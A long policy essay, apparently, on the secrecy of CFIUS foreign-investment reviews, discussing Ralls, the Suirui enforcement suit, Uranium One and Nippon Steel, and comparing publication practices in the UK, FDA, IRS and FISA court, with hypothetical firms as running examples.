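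CFIUS gives each answer only to the company that asked, but it could collect recurring questions and publish the answers without names. Its page of common questions exists for this purpose, and the entry on limited partners made informal knowledge public. CFIUS can use the page to explain what it already does, but it should ask for comments before changing a rule, as the dispute over board seats shows.

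### The Known Investor Program

The Known Investor Program is meant to speed up reviews of foreign investors whom officials already know. Before filing a deal, these investors would answer a long CFIUS questionnaire about their owners, managers, business and ties to countries that the administration treats as adversaries. CFIUS has been testing the program since May 2025 with a group drawn from its most frequent filers, according to its page on the pilot. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reported in September that the full program should start in 2027.

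The criteria that the Treasury Department proposed in February 2026 would require an investor to have submitted at least three distinct transactions in the past three years and to expect to submit another within twelve months. CFIUS must have cleared at least one of the three, or told the parties that it could not conclude action on a declaration. Brennvik filed two notices for Cedar Fork, but they concerned one deal, so it would need two more transactions. Marchetti has never filed, so it could not join even if it posed no risk. Pillsbury expects the main beneficiaries to be frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk.

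CSIS reports that many commenters told Treasury they welcomed the idea, but some investors asked what they would get in return for disclosing so much. CFIUS would still have to examine each American business, and it promises no particular outcome. An investor that has already passed several reviews might save little time. Some commenters suggested lower filing costs or a presumption that participants pose less risk.

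Swift and Soh (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors stricter screening of Chinese investment. They argue that the program eases reviews for a narrow group of investors who are already transparent, while the real danger comes from buyers who hide their owners. They cite the Chinese group Fosun, which bought an insurer of American intelligence officers in 2015 and attracted CFIUS's attention only afterward. The program was not designed to catch such buyers, so their objection is about priorities. It would have some force if officials spent scarce time on questionnaires from investors they already trusted.

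The program would mostly widen the existing gap in predictability between familiar investors and newcomers. Participants would learn what officials care about from the questionnaire and regular contact, and CFIUS would keep their answers confidential. In the pilot, CFIUS already asks participants how to improve the process. The program might still help newcomers if quicker reviews of familiar investors free staff to deal with them, which is plausible but depends on how many hours the questionnaires take. According to Debevoise, CFIUS will not hold it against investors if they stay out.

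Heifetz and Grotto had suggested broader eligibility. Some practitioners they consulted would admit any foreign investor that CFIUS had approved in the previous two years and would clear its later deals by default after 30 days, unless officials decided that a case needed more work. Brennvik would qualify under that version after a single clearance. Treasury has reason to be cautious, since a buyer that is harmless as the owner of a fashion label may be a risk as the owner of a cybersecurity company. Heifetz and Grotto would let a senior official suspend the default clearance for sensitive businesses.

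Treasury's request for comments helped newcomers more than the program it was about did. Treasury asked how CFIUS could simplify matters for first-time filers and start-ups, and what it could tell the public about common risks. Treasury also published the replies, so companies that can't afford to hire lawyers can now read the complaints of lawyers and investors. The risk matrix and the list of commonly requested documents followed within six months. The list is more useful than the matrix to a company about to file, because the company can act on every item without knowing anybody at the committee.

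## Who can check a decision made in secret?

CFIUS can block a harmless deal or impose needless conditions, and it can clear a dangerous deal. A company harmed by a block or a condition can sue, but nobody is likely to sue over a bad clearance, because the buyer got what it wanted and a losing bidder such as Marchetti would struggle to show that the law gives it a claim. Only Congress and the public could object to a bad clearance, and both usually know very little about it.

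### Ralls: what a court may review

Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to suspend or prohibit a deal, and the findings behind it. Abdelhady, a lawyer who wrote about the dispute over U.S. Steel, counted only one earlier case that had meaningfully tested this bar. That case was also the first CFIUS case decided by a federal appeals court, according to the National Law Review.

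The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) concerned an American company owned by two Chinese executives of Sany, a Chinese manufacturing group. In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies with rights to build wind farms in Oregon, where it wanted to demonstrate Sany's turbines. One site lay inside airspace that the Navy restricts for bombing practice, and the other three lay within seven miles of it.

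Ralls closed the purchase without notifying CFIUS, then submitted a notice in June after CFIUS warned that the Defense Department would otherwise start a review itself. Ralls answered questions and gave officials a presentation. In July CFIUS ordered it to stop building and stay off the sites, and in August it added limits on selling them. Neither order described the threat or the evidence. On September 28 President Obama prohibited the purchase and gave Ralls 90 days to sell. His order mentioned "credible evidence" but didn't describe it either. The obvious objection was that other foreign-owned turbines already stood near the same airspace, as the government later conceded in court.

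Ralls sued, lost in the trial court and appealed. The government argued that the bar on review covered everything the President did under section 721, including his choice not to tell Ralls his concerns. The appeals judges disagreed, because they found no clear and convincing evidence that Congress wanted to bar constitutional claims. They read the bar as protecting the President's final decision but not the procedure that led to it. The bar's text covers the President's actions and findings, not the committee's, so Lawfare, a website on national security law, overstated its scope in calling it an "outright ban on judicial review of CFIUS determinations".

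The government also argued that the dispute was a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. The judges accepted that they could not decide whether a Chinese-owned wind farm threatened national security. But Ralls was asking to see the evidence and respond to it, and courts routinely decide whether someone is entitled to that.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process of law, so Ralls had to show that it had property at stake. The trial court thought Ralls had bought the wind farms at its own risk, knowing that a President might intervene, and had passed up the chance to seek review first. The appeals judges rejected both points. Ralls fully owned the wind farm companies under state law once the purchase closed, and the regulations let buyers file for review before or after closing.

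The D.C. Circuit then set out the minimum that the government owed Ralls:

- notice of the official action,
- access to the unclassified evidence on which officials relied,
- an opportunity to rebut that evidence.

Ralls had not received notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, or a chance to rebut that evidence. Being able to present its own case was not enough, because it could not address concerns that nobody had explained to it. The appeals court called this a clear constitutional violation, although it wasn't sure that a fairer procedure would have changed the President's mind. It relied on cases about groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. In one of those, the court had required the government to show a group the unclassified evidence before depriving it of a small bank account, whereas Ralls stood to lose property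 worth $6 million.

Even after the ruling, the government may withhold classified evidence, and the President does not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive security questions. Courts cannot review whether the evidence justified his decision. If CFIUS treats the company fairly, the President need not hear from the company again. The ruling gave no rights to competitors, reporters or voters, only to the company that lost its property.

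The appeals court also revived Ralls's claims against the committee's own orders. The trial court had dismissed those claims because the President's order replaced the committee's. CFIUS orders of this kind usually end before a lawsuit over them can, so if courts reviewed only orders still in effect, they might never review any.

In November 2014 the trial court ordered CFIUS to show Ralls the unclassified information and factual findings behind its recommendation, accept a written rebuttal and send the President an updated recommendation (Daly, 2014, *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*). The government handed over a large volume of evidence and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* found the government surprisingly forthcoming. The two sides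 settled in 2015, and Sany announced that Ralls would sell the four projects to a buyer of its choice. The settlement meant that no court had to consider a second presidential decision made on a fuller record.

### Does the ruling reward classified evidence?

As McCusker warned, *Ralls* gives officials a reason to prefer secret evidence. If they rely on a news article about a buyer, they must show it to the company and consider its answer, but they don't have to do this for an intelligence report with the same information.

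Officials can't classify a company's own filing or a public share register, so much of the evidence on vulnerability and consequences will stay unclassified. Less of the threat analysis will, because it comes from the intelligence agencies. A buyer in Brennvik's position could therefore expect to see why Cedar Fork matters to the Air Force, but much less about why officials distrust Brennvik. Yet Brennvik's lawyers could most usefully correct errors about Brennvik itself, for example if an analyst had confused Brennvik's Chinese partner with another company of a similar name.

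A judge can read the classified file in private, but this is a limited safeguard. The President's findings are beyond review, so the judge would mainly check whether officials disclosed what they had to. Nobody outside the executive branch has to assess whether the secret evidence is sound. Courts have sometimes required more in other fields. In 2012, a federal appeals court in California held that the Treasury, which had frozen a charity's assets, should have tried to lessen the unfairness of using classified evidence, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the file. Congress or the courts could require the same of CFIUS without publishing any intelligence.

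The ruling may also give firmer protection to companies that close without filing than to those that file first. Mondaq pointed out that Ralls, unlike most parties to a CFIUS review, had already completed its purchase and so had property to lose. The decision left some room for other interests to qualify, but a buyer that files before closing, as Brennvik did, can't be sure that it has the same rights. Closing without filing does, however, carry a much greater risk of a forced sale.

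Few companies would use these rights in court. Most withdraw when they expect a refusal, so there is no presidential order for them to challenge. Frequent investors also have a reason not to sue, since the same officials will review their next deal. The ruling probably has more effect inside the committee, where staff now have to prepare an account of the unclassified evidence that could hold up in court.

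### The suit over Jupiter Systems

In February 2026 the government sued to enforce President Trump's July 2025 order that Suirui, a Chinese company, sell Jupiter Systems. Suirui still owned the company. The Justice Department says no administration had sued to enforce a presidential order under section 721 before.

The Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), contains the kind of history that CFIUS never publishes. Suirui bought Jupiter in February 2020 without filing. CFIUS asked for a notice in March 2024 and received one in October. In December it told the companies that somebody could compromise Jupiter's products, which are built into military and critical infrastructure systems, to reach data or disable those systems. It proposed conditions, and the government says the companies rejected them after barely engaging with them. In January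 2025 CFIUS rejected the notice because the companies had answered its questions late, and in April it opened a review on its own initiative so that talks about conditions could continue. During that review it concluded that only abandoning the deal would be enough. After the President's order, officials twice extended the deadline for a sale, finally to February 3, 2026. The government sued six days after Suirui missed that deadline.

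The government asked the court to put Jupiter under a receiver, an independent manager who answers to the judge, while the case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments. Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms and argued that CFIUS had violated *Ralls* by giving it a summary of the unclassified evidence instead of the evidence itself. The Justice Department replied that the trial court could not consider this defense, because section 721 sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit.

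On May 26 Judge Amir Ali let the companies raise the defense but rejected it. He found that CFIUS's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence, and that the companies had been able to respond. Ralls had been told nothing, so practice has improved since 2012. But if the ruling stands, CFIUS can meet its duty by describing evidence in letters, without releasing the documents. A company would then have less to work with than Ralls, which eventually obtained documents, because it couldn't check CFIUS's descriptions against their sources.

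In explaining the need for a receiver, the judge wrote that Jupiter's systems "could potentially be accessed, and the data on those systems exploited" (The Wire China, *Behind the Screens*, 2026). He also cited Chinese laws that require Suirui to share information with the Chinese government on request. Jupiter Systems (2026) told customers that the receiver, Bradley Sharp, would manage daily operations. Suirui and Jupiter appealed within three days (Mathur-Ashton, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*, 2026).

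The ruling on defenses may matter most to later companies. *The Right to Raise Due Process Defenses in CFIUS Enforcement Actions*, written by two lawyers for Notice & Comment, supports the ruling partly with the 1988 conference report, in which Congress's negotiators wrote that courts could still review matters other than the President's findings. The lawyers also explain that winning might not help a company much, because a court that found a violation would effectively cancel the order, but the President could reissue it after a proper hearing. They think the defense is most valuable when a new administration takes office during the lawsuit, because the new administration may see the risk differently.

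The case settled a point of procedure and also showed outsiders some of the committee's reasoning. Marchetti can now read how a concern about military electronics arose, how CFIUS handled late answers, and which connection troubled it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the committee traced an indirect interest in Suirui, with a right to appoint a director, to an entity on the US list of Chinese military companies. These details come much closer to a precedent than anything in the annual report. The government could disclose them because section 721 allows disclosure in legal proceedings.

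Still, the government wrote the complaint to win its case, and the complaint doesn't explain why CFIUS was willing to discuss conditions in April 2025 but would accept only a sale by July. Suirui's lack of cooperation may explain the change, or officials in the new administration may have taken a harder line. No judge could pursue the question, because both sides agreed that the courts could not review the President's decision.

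Court protection also takes time. Almost eleven months passed between the President's order and the appointment of a receiver, while Suirui, which he considered a security threat, kept control of a military supplier. In Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent* (2026), Loyaan Egal, a partner at the firm, said of the case, "When anything is the first, it's usually not going to be the quickest." The order and two extensions gave Suirui about seven of those months to sell, and the judge ruled about three and a half months after the complaint.

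### What Congress learns, and when

In *Ralls*, the government's lawyers argued that Congress had meant to hold Presidents to account itself, rather than leave that to the courts. They cited the duty to send Congress a written report on each presidential decision. According to the 1992 conference report, those reports would help "Congress and the public develop an understanding" of the policies behind the decisions. But Congress had replaced that duty in 2007, so the government was relying partly on a check that no longer existed. The judges described what remained as an annual review after the fact.

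For deals that CFIUS clears, the few members of Congress who receive certified notices and reports can request a briefing only after CFIUS has concluded all action. By then the deal has its safe harbor, so a senator who finds the conditions too weak can't have them changed unless one of the narrow grounds for reopening applies. The briefing may be classified, and most other members have no right to one.

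The 2007 reform, with its certificates and briefings, was meant to keep Congress from being surprised by CFIUS decisions, as it had been the year before. In January 2006 CFIUS cleared, without opening the longer investigation, a deal that would have let DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, run terminals at six American ports. Members of both parties learned of the clearance from the press and were furious. The White House then said that President Bush had also heard about it only after the decision. DP World gave up and sold the American operations, although nobody had shown publicly that the committee had misjudged the risk.

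Congress has been better at changing the rules, as it did in 2007 and 2018, than at checking particular cases. A member who learns something troubling in a briefing can't tell voters what it was. She can only press officials privately, hold a hearing on general policy, or propose a new law. Outsiders can't easily tell how often members ask for briefings or whether officials ever act differently afterward.

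The law review note *A Tale of Two Statutes* proposes borrowing accountability safeguards from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Presidents use to impose sanctions. That law requires a President to declare a national emergency publicly and report to Congress regularly, and Congress can vote to end the emergency. Public declarations would at least give lawmakers and voters something to debate, but the safeguards have been a weak restraint. Presidents have kept some sanctions emergencies going for decades, and Congress has rarely tried to end one. The safeguards would also be a poor fit for the hundreds of cases CFIUS clears each year, because no President makes a decision in them.

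### Uranium One

The Uranium One deal is the best example of a clearance that raised suspicions Congress and the public could neither confirm nor dismiss. Uranium One was a Canadian company with uranium mines and licenses in the United States. In 2010 a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, agreed to buy a controlling stake. Senior House Republicans wrote to the Treasury Secretary to oppose the deal while CFIUS was reviewing it. The committee cleared it that October.

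In 2015, reporters described large donations to the Clinton Foundation from people connected with Uranium One. Hillary Clinton had been Secretary of State in 2010, and her department was a member of CFIUS. During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump accused her of giving away a fifth of America's uranium in exchange for the money.

People could rebut part of this from public information. The State Department was one of nine members, and only the President could have blocked the sale. The official who represented the department on the committee said that Clinton had never intervened with him on a CFIUS matter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which separately approved the transfer of the licenses, had announced that neither company held a license to export uranium, so the deal did not let Russia export the uranium.

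CFIUS could not add its own reasons, which left open whether the State Department argued for approval, whether anybody raised the Obama administration's wish for better relations with Moscow (a concern reporters raised at the time), and whether the committee knew that the FBI was already investigating bribery at another American business connected to Rosatom. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, asked several agencies that last question in 2017, seven years after the clearance. That he still had to ask shows how little Congress had learned through the system. The Justice Department later had a federal prosecutor look into the affair, and no charges over the clearance followed.

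A published explanation in 2010 would probably have helped neutral readers judge the decision. CFIUS could have explained, for example, that the mines produced little of the uranium American reactors used and that export rules covered the remaining risk. This probably would not have persuaded Clinton's opponents, many of whom ignored the export restriction even though it was public. Without an explanation, neutral readers had only an unproven accusation and a denial from people with an interest in denying it.

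There appears to be no published poll on whether Americans trust CFIUS or how many have heard of it. Claims that its secrecy damages public confidence therefore rest on cases like this one, which became famous because a presidential candidate was involved. Such cases are weak evidence about the hundreds of clearances that the public did not notice.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for almost $15 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale. U.S. Steel is based in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania was likely to be decisive in the 2024 presidential election. In January 2024 Trump promised to block the deal. In March, while CFIUS was still reviewing it, President Biden said that U.S. Steel should remain in American ownership. The public knew what both candidates wanted long before anyone in government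 described a security risk.

The first description of CFIUS's concerns came from a leaked letter that reporters obtained in September. In it, CFIUS told the companies that the sale could reduce American steel production and so threaten supplies for transport, construction and other critical uses. It also worried that U.S. Steel might be less willing to seek tariffs against cheap imports under Japanese ownership. Nippon Steel disputed both points, and the companies withdrew and refiled their notice, which moved the deadline past the election. In late December the committee told Biden that its members could not agree. According to press accounts, the US Trade Representative's office firmly opposed the sale, while other agencies thought conditions could deal with any risk.

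Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on January 3, 2025. His order contained the usual finding of credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security, and he also issued a short statement about the importance of an American-owned steel industry. Neither explained why the conditions Nippon Steel had offered were inadequate, although they reportedly included a government veto over cuts in production capacity.

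Three days later the companies asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the order. They argued that Biden had decided for political reasons before the review ended, which made the review a sham, and that officials had hardly responded to their draft agreements. The case would have been harder for them to win than *Ralls*. They had learned at least some of the committee's concerns, so they needed the court to accept that a hearing is unfair if the person deciding has already announced the result. They also had not closed the deal, so the court might first have had to decide whether they had any property to protect.

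The judges never ruled. CFIUS had extended the deadline for abandoning the deal to June, so it was still pending when Trump took office. In April, Trump ordered a new review and told the committee to tell the companies its concerns and let them respond. The court paused the case. On June 13, Trump allowed the sale on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and the deal closed five days later.

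Under the agreement, Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. Most directors and the chief executive must be American citizens. The government also received a single "golden share", which lets the President veto, among other things, moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, transferring production or jobs abroad, and cutting the promised investment. The terms of the share became public through company statements and filings. The government did not publish the risk analysis that section 721 requires before CFIUS may impose or negotiate conditions.

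Within six months, two Presidents reached opposite conclusions about the same buyer and the same mills under the same legal test. Both decisions can be defended. Section 721 directs officials to consider whether domestic industry can meet defense needs, so steel capacity is a legitimate concern even when the buyer comes from an allied country. Biden could have thought that no promise would bind a foreign owner in a downturn, and Trump could have thought that the golden share solved that problem.

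But there is also a good deal of evidence of political motives. Biden and Trump had both taken a position before they saw the committee's analysis, and Trump then reversed his. A veto over the company's name is hard to connect with any risk to national security. The leaked concern about tariffs looks more like trade policy than a fear that Japan would use U.S. Steel against the United States. The legal test starts with a foreign person's intent and capability to do harm, and the public case against Nippon Steel was weakest on that point.

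A duty to publish reasons would have forced Biden to explain why a veto on capacity cuts was not enough, and Trump to explain what remaining risk justified a government share. Both Presidents could still have considered votes in Pennsylvania, and either explanation might have been unconvincing, but voters could have judged for themselves. Because the review was secret, both could instead point to an analysis that the public could not read. Details still leaked, selected to suit whoever released them, and CFIUS could neither confirm nor correct them.

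### Does secrecy protect officials from politics?

A serious argument for secrecy is that it protects officials from pressure. A career official who thinks a popular deal is dangerous, or an unpopular one harmless, can say so more freely if her name and argument won't appear in the press. Companies can't easily lobby against an agency, and members of Congress can't threaten its budget over one case, if they don't know how it voted. The Nippon Steel case offers some support for this argument. If the press accounts were right, several agencies kept favoring approval with conditions for months after the President had announced his opposition to the deal, which they might not have done if their positions had been public.

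But their independence didn't change the result, because the President made the decision and needed no public reason to overrule them. If his order had had to address the committee's analysis, departing from it would at least have hurt him politically. Secrecy protects officials much better from outsiders than from the White House, but it doesn't fully protect them from either. According to Heifetz and Grotto, some officials demand conditions because they fear criticism, so they evidently expect that their clearances may become public.

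Critics such as McCusker want CFIUS to explain its decisions. It could do so as judges do, publishing the reasons for the result while keeping its memoranda and votes secret. This would be hardest in the cases that most need an explanation, when officials can't agree. The officials would have to write an explanation that the President then accepts or rejects in public, and an administration could press them to soften it. Requiring CFIUS to publish the explanation after the case closes, signed by the senior official who already certifies clearances to Congress, would reduce that pressure but not remove it.

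## How do other confidential review bodies publish their reasoning?

British law requires something close to the signed explanation that CFIUS never gives. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister can issue a final order that attaches conditions to the purchase of a company, prohibits it or unwinds it, and the government must publish a notice of that order. If Brennvik had bought a British sensor maker on the terms it accepted for Cedar Fork, Marchetti could have read a summary of those terms online.

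### Named orders in Britain

The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) lists the orders by year and names the companies. It includes orders on the American firm IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing company, and on a joint venture between the University of Liverpool and the Chinese company Pinggao. Each notice summarizes the order and the reasons for it. The Act lets the minister leave out anything that would harm a company's business or national security, so the officials who ran the review also edit the public version.

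The British government publishes short reasons for its decisions. In 2022 it ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of Newport Wafer Fab in Wales. It warned in its notice that know-how from future semiconductor work at the site could undermine British capabilities, and that the site gave access to the expertise of neighboring chip companies. It did not explain why it thought conditions short of a sale would fail. The American statements about HieFo also lacked this explanation.

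The UK government need not publish anything about a deal before it makes a final order, and most deals never get one. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications and reviewed 1,220 notified deals. It called in 54 of those deals for a full assessment, along with six that nobody had notified. It made nine final orders, eight imposing conditions and one blocking a deal. Only five of the nine began as ordinary notifications, so a company that notified had roughly a 1 in 250 chance of appearing in a published notice.

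CFIUS clears about one deal in ten with a mitigation agreement, so the British rule would expose a much larger share of CFIUS filers than it does in Britain. This is partly because British law requires buyers in 17 sensitive sectors to notify even if they are British. Buyers with UK links accounted for 72% of the notifications the government accepted.

The British annual report also breaks down outcomes by country and sector, which CFIUS does not do. Buyers with Chinese links accounted for 30% of call-ins and three of the nine orders. Advanced materials featured in five orders and data infrastructure in three. Numbers this small might reveal what happened to a particular company in a CFIUS report, but the British government has already named the companies.

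Katten (2026), a law firm, lists the usual kinds of condition, including information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property. It advises buyers in sectors that have attracted conditions to estimate what similar terms would cost them and negotiate the price accordingly. But one year's orders are an uncertain guide to the next year's. Defense accounted for nine of the 17 orders in 2024–25. A year later it still had the most call-ins, at 47%, but advanced materials had overtaken it in final orders. The median time for deals that ended in an order, 122 working days or nearly six months, is probably a more dependable guide.

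British notifications rose by 46% in two years, so naming companies has not stopped them from notifying. This is weak evidence of how CFIUS's voluntary filers would react, however, because 1,135 of the 1,324 notifications were mandatory. A better test would be to track whether the number of voluntary notifications, which was 147, falls after a widely reported order.

### Drug approvals and rejections

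The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also names companies, and it publishes much more reasoning than the British government does. When it approves a drug, it posts its reviewers' memoranda, including their doubts, after removing trade secrets. The FDA must by law do this within 30 days if the drug has a new active ingredient. A competitor can read why reviewers accepted one trial and criticized another.

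The FDA was slower to publish its refusals. If it will not approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The FDA's *Complete Response Letters* page says that these letters reflect the agency's analysis of the company's data and describe specific deficiencies. The FDA usually released the letter with the approval package if the drug later won approval, but kept it secret if the company gave up, leaving investors with only the company's account of the FDA's objections.

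FDA argued in July 2025 that these accounts were often incomplete. According to ConsultantLive's *FDA Publishes CRLs for Past Drug, Biological Product Applications* (2025), the agency said that the public does not hear about 40% of its calls for a new clinical trial. It also said that companies keep making the same mistakes because nobody shares the lessons of failed applications. Brennvik's announcement similarly mentioned that its deal had been cleared but left out the conditions.

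The first release was less dramatic than FDA suggested because the vast majority of its more than 200 letters were already public in the approval packages, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*. The policy changed that September, when FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025) write in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never had access to such letters. FDA promised to release new ones promptly.

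CFIUS would be doing something similar if it published its objections to a deal while the companies were deciding whether to refile. FDA can publish at that stage for two reasons. Its rejection letters are about a drug and the evidence for it, so they do not rest on intelligence about the applicant. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States also has to apply, even if a rejection would be embarrassing, whereas most companies that file with CFIUS could choose not to.

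FDA could check whether the letters help by comparing the faults in new applications with those it has already described publicly. Drug trials often take years, though, so most applications arriving now come from research that companies planned before they could read the letters.

### Tax rulings with the names removed

A private letter ruling is the closest parallel to a voluntary CFIUS filing. A taxpayer planning an unusual transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) how it will tax the transaction, and the answer binds the IRS in that taxpayer's case. Like a company seeking safe harbor, the taxpayer discloses private information to get certainty. The IRS did not publish these rulings until the 1970s, so tax lawyers who had seen many of them had the same kind of advantage that CFIUS specialists have today.

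Tax Analysts, a nonprofit publisher, sued under FOIA for the IRS's rulings. At least two federal appeals courts held, in 1974 and 1975, that the IRS had to release rulings on request, according to *Grenier v. US Internal Revenue Service* (1978), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. According to the blog Federal Tax Procedure, courts did not all agree, but they raised concerns about a secret body of law.

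A statement in the record of the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1975) proposed making the rulings public. The law would protect personal privacy in every case, and business data to a degree that took account of the public's interest in disclosure. The statement concluded that existing law gave no adequate basis for these distinctions, so Congress should write a new law.

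In 1976 Congress opened IRS rulings and their background files to public inspection, subject to deletions (Tax Notes, *Sec. 6110 Public inspection of written determinations*). The taxpayer proposes deletions when requesting a ruling, and the IRS decides which to make and gives notice of what it intends to publish. The ruling normally becomes public 75 to 90 days later, though the taxpayer can ask for a postponement if the transaction is not finished. The taxpayer can sue if they think the IRS has deleted too little, and members of the public can sue if they think it has deleted too much.

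Under the IRS regulation on deletions, the test for anonymity is whether a person who knows the relevant community could identify the taxpayer. The community depends on the transaction. If a steel company buys blast furnaces, the community includes other steel producers and furnace makers. If it buys land for a building to house the furnaces, the community also includes people who live or do business nearby.

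Filers cannot use the deletions to hide the IRS's reasoning. In *Anonymous v. Commissioner*, an organization that had lost its tax exemption tried to stop the IRS from publishing the letter that revoked the exemption. Judge Lauber held that the IRS had to publish the letter with the necessary deletions, but that the law did not authorize it to delete the whole discussion of private inurement, the improper use of an exempt organization's money to benefit insiders. His opinion replaces the facts it conceals with labels such as "Date 1" and "Date 4."

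For decades, IRS regulations kept letters that denied or revoked a tax exemption completely secret, unlike approvals. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that this defeated the purpose of the law, and the IRS then announced that it would make the letters public. The FDA also released its approvals long before most of its final rejections. Refusals are often more useful to later applicants than approvals, but they are also the decisions that applicants most want to keep private.

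The 1976 law bars anyone from citing a published ruling as precedent, so the IRS can treat the next taxpayer differently without having to justify departing from an earlier ruling. Tax lawyers still read the rulings as evidence of how the agency thinks. CFIUS could also publish decisions that cannot be cited as precedent, which would largely address its concern that every deal depends on its own facts.

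Taxpayers kept requesting rulings after publication began. Ezel's *IRS Written Determinations*, an online index, listed 40,104 published documents in October 2026 and was still adding new ones, although some are internal legal advice that no taxpayer requested. It is much harder to tell whether publication reduced the number of requests, because the 1976 act also changed much else in tax law. Even so, the IRS provides the best evidence that people will keep filing voluntarily when an agency publishes its reasoning without their names. Its advantages over CFIUS are that its rulings involve no intelligence and that it has a very large number of cases.

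### Opinions of the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government requests for intelligence surveillance, usually after hearing only the government. It has to protect secrets more sensitive than a company's business plans. Some of its opinions interpret the law in ways that affect millions of people.

Voluntary disclosure failed at first. Officials promised to review the FISA court's significant opinions for release, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results* reported that after two years they had declassified nothing. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress responded in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney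 General, to review for release every opinion that contains "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law".

The government may redact parts of an opinion. If even a redacted version would endanger national security, the Attorney General can publish a summary instead. As Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 1872* shows, the summary must state that the Attorney General prepared it and that it is not part of the court's opinion. Readers cannot check the summary against the original.

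A weakness of this arrangement is that the executive branch both asks the court for permission to conduct surveillance and decides how much of the court's answer the public may read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that more than a year after the law passed, the government had not used it to release any opinion written before June 2015. EFF sued for the older opinions and lost a ruling in 2019. According to Mackey (2019), in *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*, the ruling blunted a key provision of the reform. The government has released redacted opinions under the law, and EFF credits the releases partly to years of pressure and litigation.

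In 2024 Congress gave the government 180 days to complete each review, but lawmakers may need an opinion sooner. In spring 2026 the Senate was debating whether to renew Section 702, which allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had written to the Director of National Intelligence's office and the Justice Department about a new opinion from the court. The senators expected the government to release it within 15 days, in time to inform the debate.

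According to the *Assessment Report* of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), judges have made the reviews easier by writing significant opinions with the expectation that the public will read them. CFIUS officials could do the same by putting a memo's general reasoning in one part and the company facts and intelligence in another. This would be easiest for rulings on jurisdiction.

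### The outbound investment program

Treasury's Office of Investment Security, which runs CFIUS, may soon have to publish anonymized guidance under another law. The office also administers restrictions on American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology and AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains how Congress wrote this program into law in December 2025. Congress exempted the filings from FOIA, as it had done for CFIUS, but told Treasury to create a process through which investors could get guidance.

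Treasury's earlier regulations gave Congress a model for the allowance for anonymized data in section 4588, the program's secrecy clause. The regulations, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, let Treasury publish anonymized data and disclose other information in the national interest, if an official at least as senior as an Assistant Secretary approves. Section 721(c) gives CFIUS no such power.

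Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) describes the lack of answers from Treasury as the greatest difficulty investors faced in the outbound investment program's first eleven months. Treasury had decided against issuing advisory opinions and relied on published answers to common questions, but by December 2025 it had added none since May. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds with filings of their own to protect, asked Treasury to publish anonymized notifications and determinations, according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*.

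Treasury proposed new rules for its outbound investment program on October 22, 2026, and the public can comment until December 7. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) reports that the rules would offer investors confidential, nonbinding feedback and allow Treasury to issue anonymized guidance to the public. If Treasury gives most of its feedback in private, the program will closely resemble CFIUS's private consultations.

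Treasury also has so few cases that a detailed answer could reveal whose case it was. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in 21 months, or roughly five a month. An answer about a venture fund's stake in a Chinese maker of chip-packaging equipment might fit only one of them. Treasury would probably have to remove the details and write a general question, as it has already done more than 50 times. General answers explain how officials read a rule, but not how they weighed the facts of a case.

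Penalties can give more specific guidance. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) describes Treasury's first enforcement action under the outbound investment program, a $200,000 penalty for failing to report an AI investment of about $92,000. Fund managers can see from those figures that they can be penalized for failing to report even a small investment.

### Redacting the Cedar Fork clearance

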